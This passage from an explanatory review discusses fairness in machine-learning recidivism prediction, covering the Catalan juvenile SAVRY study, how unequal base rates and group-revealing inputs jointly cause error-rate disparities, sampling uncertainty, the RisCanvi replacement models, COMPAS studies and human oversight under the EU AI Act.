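The argument for using dynamic features is strongest when a score affects how long or how strictly the state controls someone, and weaker when the score is used only to estimate how many people will reoffend, since static features predict that slightly better. A model that uses dynamic features also doesn't necessarily give young people control over their scores. The lists after LFR include poor parental management and community disorganization, which can change but which a teenager can do little about. A dynamic feature helps only if improving it lowers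 the score, a condition that some later researchers built into their models.

### Can the two causes be separated?

Miron and colleagues treat unequal base rates of recidivism and inputs that reveal group membership as two sources of disparity, each explaining part of it. But the two are related, since an input linked to nationality helps predict recidivism partly because the base rates differ by nationality.

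Suppose that 60% of the young people in one province and 25% in another are foreigners, and that the province itself has no effect on reoffending. At the Catalan base rates of 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards, about 40% of the young people in the first province will reoffend and 36% in the second. A model will learn that living in the first province is a risk factor. If both groups reoffended at 32%, the two provinces would have the same rate, and knowing the province would not improve the model's predictions. The disparity in this example therefore requires both a gap in base rates and an input that reveals the group.

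Delinquent friends are a different case if having them predicts reoffending among both Spaniards and foreigners, because the feature then stays useful when base rates are equal. If foreigners more often have delinquent friends, this may be one reason they reoffend more often. The difference in features would then partly cause the gap in base rates, and it would make little sense to ask how much each contributes to the disparity on its own.

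The first case seems closer to the Catalan data, because the other recorded inputs explained little of the gap by nationality in the 2019 regression. A model therefore gains mainly from having nationality or a proxy for it among its inputs.

Two theoretical results tie the causes together more generally. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers features that have the same distribution in both groups, and also the same distribution among reoffenders in both groups and among non-reoffenders in both groups. It proves that if base rates differ, such features have no predictive value at all. The arithmetic of high-risk labels gives the intuition. If two groups have the same error rates, the shares labelled high risk differ by

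(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)

where the true positive rate is the share of reoffenders labelled high risk. With unequal base rates, this is zero only if the method flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, which is no better than guessing. With equal base rates the conflict disappears.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about methods such as LFR. When the test data resemble the training data, as they do in the Catalan study, removing group information that ordinary training would use harms performance.

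EBR and LFR may have similar effects because each removes one of two conditions necessary for the disparity. If each correction alone removed 80% of a disparity, the two causes could not account for separate shares of it, because the shares would add up to 160%. Miron and colleagues applied the corrections only one at a time. Applying both to the same model would help to test this explanation, because if it is right, the second correction should add little to the first.

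## How reliable are the findings, and what has later research shown?

The error bars on the disparities in the 2020 paper are 95% confidence intervals, but they only show how much the results varied across the 20 random seeds. Every seed uses the same 855 people, so the bars don't show how much the results might differ in another sample of young offenders. Some of the rates are based on very few people, such as the 22 women who reoffended or the 57 Maghrebis who did not.

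### Variation between samples of people

Logistic regression on demographics and criminal history had an AUC of 0.72, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across seeds. By a standard formula, the sampling error for 321 reoffenders and 534 non-reoffenders is about 0.019, roughly five times as large. Even with this larger error, the model's 0.06 lead over the expert's rating is probably real. When logistic regression was trained on SAVRY features alone, its lead was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

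The same kind of calculation is possible for the disparities. The table uses the study's head counts and invented error rates chosen to resemble the published results.

| Comparison | People behind the smaller group's rate | Invented rates | Ratio | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, foreigners and Spaniards | 178 | 36% and 20% | 1.80 | 1.35–2.39 |
| False positives, Maghrebis and Spaniards | 57 | 30% and 20% | 1.50 | 0.96–2.35 |
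| False positives, women and men | 86 | 12% and 36% | 0.33 | 0.19–0.60 |
| False negatives, women and men | 22 | 55% and 35% | 1.57 | 1.04–2.36 |

These ranges are approximate. Averaging over seeds would narrow them a little, and retraining the models on new people would widen them. Still, they suggest that sampling chance does not explain the near-doubling of false positives for foreigners or the lower false positive rate for women. A disparity of 1.5 for Maghrebis, however, would be compatible with parity.

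Small numbers also weaken the favourable findings about SAVRY. If SAVRY Sum had a false positive rate of 35% for both Maghrebis and Spaniards, the observed ratio would be 1, with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5. A result inside the acceptable band of 0.8 to 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that the true disparity is inside it.

Petersen and colleagues examined this problem in the wider Catalan dataset. They used 4,652 cases, most without a SAVRY assessment, and trained one model on demographics, criminal history and the type of programme each person had completed. They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and examined 41 overlapping groups, defined by sex, age, origin and province, with at least 100 test cases each. For each group, they created 200 bootstrapped test sets by randomly sampling its members with replacement until each set was as large as the group. They used the spread of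 results across these sets to estimate the sampling uncertainty.

The model's overall AUC was above 0.7, but the uncertainty in small groups was so high that Petersen and colleagues called reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible". They measured calibration and AUC rather than error-rate disparities, so they did not directly retest the 2020 results. But the 108 women and 127 Maghrebis in the SAVRY sample would only just have met Petersen and colleagues' minimum group size, and each error rate is calculated from only some of those people.

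### Causes the study did not test

Miron and colleagues name several possible causes of disparity that their experiments could not examine. The most important is policing, because they predict rearrest. If foreigners and Spaniards reoffended equally often, police would have to catch foreign reoffenders 1.44 times as often as Spanish ones to produce the recorded rates of 46% and 32%. A smaller difference in policing would explain part of the gap.

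Neither Catalan paper measures how policing differs by nationality. There is more evidence from the United States, where Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests, according to survey-based estimates cited in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026). These figures show that arrest records can be badly skewed, but they cannot be applied to foreigners in Catalonia.

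Miron and colleagues reply that their setting remains relevant as long as real systems would learn from similar records. This fairly defends the study as a forecast of what such a system would do, but it does not help establish how often foreigners really reoffend. Equalizing base rates cannot show this either, because the procedure works the same way whether the recorded gap comes from behaviour, policing or earlier structural discrimination.

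Selection is another problem, because the young people with a SAVRY assessment posed a higher risk than the rest. If staff used different standards to select foreigners and Spaniards for assessment, the gap in base rates among the 855 who were assessed could differ from the gap among all young offenders. The authors note that release did not depend on the assessment. This avoids a problem in bail research, where outcomes are missing for defendants who were not released, but it does not rule out bias from the choice of whom to assess.

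The inputs may also be less informative for some groups. SAVRY's designers had mostly young men in mind, and some risk factors may predict reoffending differently for young women. Miron and colleagues repeated their analysis with features specific to each group and found no substantial differences, but the data included 22 female reoffenders, so even a sizeable difference would be hard to detect.

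### What "cause" means in the study

When Miron and colleagues call unequal base rates a cause of disparity, they mean that changing the base rates in the training data changes the model's errors. An experiment on the training data is a suitable way to test this causal claim, but it does not explain why the base rates differ.

Equalizing base rates in the training data by adding copies of foreign non-reoffenders also makes the foreign group larger. In the full dataset, its share would rise from 39% to 48%. The authors report no control experiment that adds as many copies of foreigners while keeping their reoffending rate at 46%. If such an experiment left the disparity unchanged, the improvement would be due to the base rate rather than the group's size.

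Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, asked a different causal question, whether Black defendants would have received different COMPAS predictions if they had been white. Nobody can observe the same person as both, so they matched 1,893 Black defendants with white defendants who were similar on other recorded characteristics and compared the predictions.

Khademi and Honavar tried four ways of matching. With the one that gave the best matches, the odds of being predicted to reoffend were 1.87 times as high for Black defendants. One other method gave a statistically significant result, with odds about 2.1 times as high. The remaining two gave smaller estimates, about 1.3 and 1.4, that were not significant. This is a mixed result, although Khademi and Honavar call their evidence strong. All four estimates put the odds higher for Black defendants, but the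 size of the effect depends heavily on the matching method.

Matching also treats the recorded characteristics as neutral. If police arrest Black people more readily, two defendants with the same record may have behaved differently, and matching on the record hides that part of the disparity.

Khademi and Honavar's question would be easier to answer for a Catalan model that includes nationality among its inputs. A researcher could switch a person's recorded nationality and see how the prediction changes. This would measure the model's direct use of nationality, but it would miss any effect through correlated inputs such as province. The 2019 regression, which held the other inputs fixed, comes close to this test.

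### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

Miron and colleagues write that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness has to be checked case by case, and their two corrections differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy.

Castillo, who co-wrote the study, later tested the trade-off on RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used for adult prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. RisCanvi uses logistic regression on 20 static and 23 dynamic features to rate prisoners as low, medium or high risk. Prison staff consider the rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

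*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that a 2024 audit by Dribia found two main problems with RisCanvi. The tool missed many people who later reoffended, and its false positive rates differed significantly between Spaniards and foreigners. The auditors recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees.

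To find a simpler replacement, Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. No factor could have negative points, so progress on a dynamic feature could never raise a person's score. This addresses Miron and colleagues' complaint that a young person cannot improve a score based on static features.

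They then searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups. The search produced 78 models. Their final method gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of these models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

The table shows the results for the 1,881 people released in 2019 and, for comparison, the gap in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders correctly labelled high risk and the share of non-reoffenders correctly labelled low risk. The gap is the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups, in percentage points.

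| Method | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap in test data | Gap in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Scoring system without the fairness search | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 30.1 |
| Lowest score from the pool | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 14.2 |

The lowest-score method matched CatBoost's balanced accuracy and almost eliminated the gap in false positive rates. This is good evidence that accuracy does not always require a large disparity. But while the lowest-score method wrongly labeled far fewer people high risk, it missed 31% of reoffenders, compared with 12% for CatBoost. Its gap in false negative rates was also no smaller than CatBoost's, at 5.9 percentage points against 5.4.

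Part of this difference comes from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could include only people who had already reoffended, because the others' five-year follow-up was not complete by the test year, so about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest of 78 scores partly offsets this. A stricter comparison would have raised CatBoost's cutoff until both methods had the same overall false positive rate.

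The 0.5-point gap is also imprecise. If a third of the people in the test set were foreigners, as in the whole dataset, sampling error alone could move a gap between foreigners and Spaniards by about five points in either direction. The scoring system without the fairness search had a gap of 30.1 points in training and 2.5 in testing, so most of the improvement over CatBoost in the test data was present before the search for fairer models.

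Other differences limit how far the result applies to the juvenile study. RisCanvi assesses adults, and "reoffending" there means returning to prison to serve a new sentence, not just being arrested. The training set was also much larger. The base rates by nationality were closer, at 42% for foreigners and 37% for Spaniards. By Chouldechova's identity, if predictive values and false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate would be 1.23 times as high for foreigners as for Spaniards, compared with 1.82 times in the juvenile data. Equal error rates are therefore easier to reach in the RisCanvi data. Women also returned to prison more often than men (47% compared with 38%), the reverse of the pattern in the juvenile data.

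Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge the trade-off on different grounds. They trained models on COMPAS data and required them to label similar shares of each racial group high risk. In the most constrained model, measured accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and by 4.51% for everyone else. They argue that this drop is not a true loss to society, because rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending.

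The outcome in this part of their analysis was the COMPAS risk score, so the drop shows how far the constrained model departed from COMPAS, not how much worse it predicted rearrest. Their general point about measurement still applies to Catalonia. If the arrest records overstate reoffending by foreigners, a correction that lowers foreigners' scores could look less accurate when tested against those records while predicting actual behaviour better. But they acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so nobody can confirm that a constrained model predicts actual behaviour better.

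### A European case in a field built on COMPAS

Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms and Recidivism*, reviewed 126 papers on the subject and found that the number published rose clearly after 2016. They suggest two reasons for the increase: ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The review may overstate the share of research that is American, because they searched one of their five databases for US studies only, but Miron and colleagues also describe most research on machine learning in criminal risk assessment as American.

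The Catalan study adds a European juvenile case in which the main concern is nationality rather than race. The researchers had the professional's rating on every SAVRY item, so they could compare trained models with human judgment of the same people. The debate over COMPAS, which is a trade secret, lacked such data. The Catalan researchers also published their code and processed data.

The models' accuracy was typical for the field. Miron and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for COMPAS and 0.65 to 0.66 for another American tool, the Public Safety Assessment. SAVRY did worse in Catalonia than elsewhere, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66, compared with a typical 0.71 in earlier reviews. The models may therefore have outperformed SAVRY partly because it did unusually badly in this study, perhaps because the study counted all rearrests rather than only those for violence.

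### Human oversight and European law

Miron and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in decisions, partly because an automated system can repeat the same bias across many more cases than one professional can. They also call for more research on how people work with models. Castillo and Tolan contributed to such research in a 2025 user study with Manuel Portela and others, which examined how people predict reoffending with algorithmic support. Singh and Castillo cite the study as finding that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, and that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured approach but can overrule the model.

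These findings support oversight by trained staff, but they also show that human reviewers can introduce errors of their own. The Catalan experts' ratings are another example, since they produced more false positives for Maghrebis than for Spaniards. Oversight can also fail when others disregard the staff's decision. Singh and Castillo describe press reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi rating and explained why, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole.

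In their 2020 paper, Miron and colleagues classified recidivism prediction as high-risk under the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The White Paper proposed two criteria, the sector and the particular use. Recidivism prediction met both because it is used in the public sector, which includes the courts, and can significantly affect a person's rights.

The White Paper was only a policy proposal, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made the high-risk category law. That category includes recidivism risk assessment. According to Singh and Castillo, the Act's requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and periodic evaluation. The EU's data protection regulation also gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means.

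The Act also requires high-risk systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training data. Singh and Castillo see this feedback as a particular problem for tools trained on rearrests, because it can reinforce unequal arrest rates. A juvenile system built like the models in the 2020 study would have the same problem.
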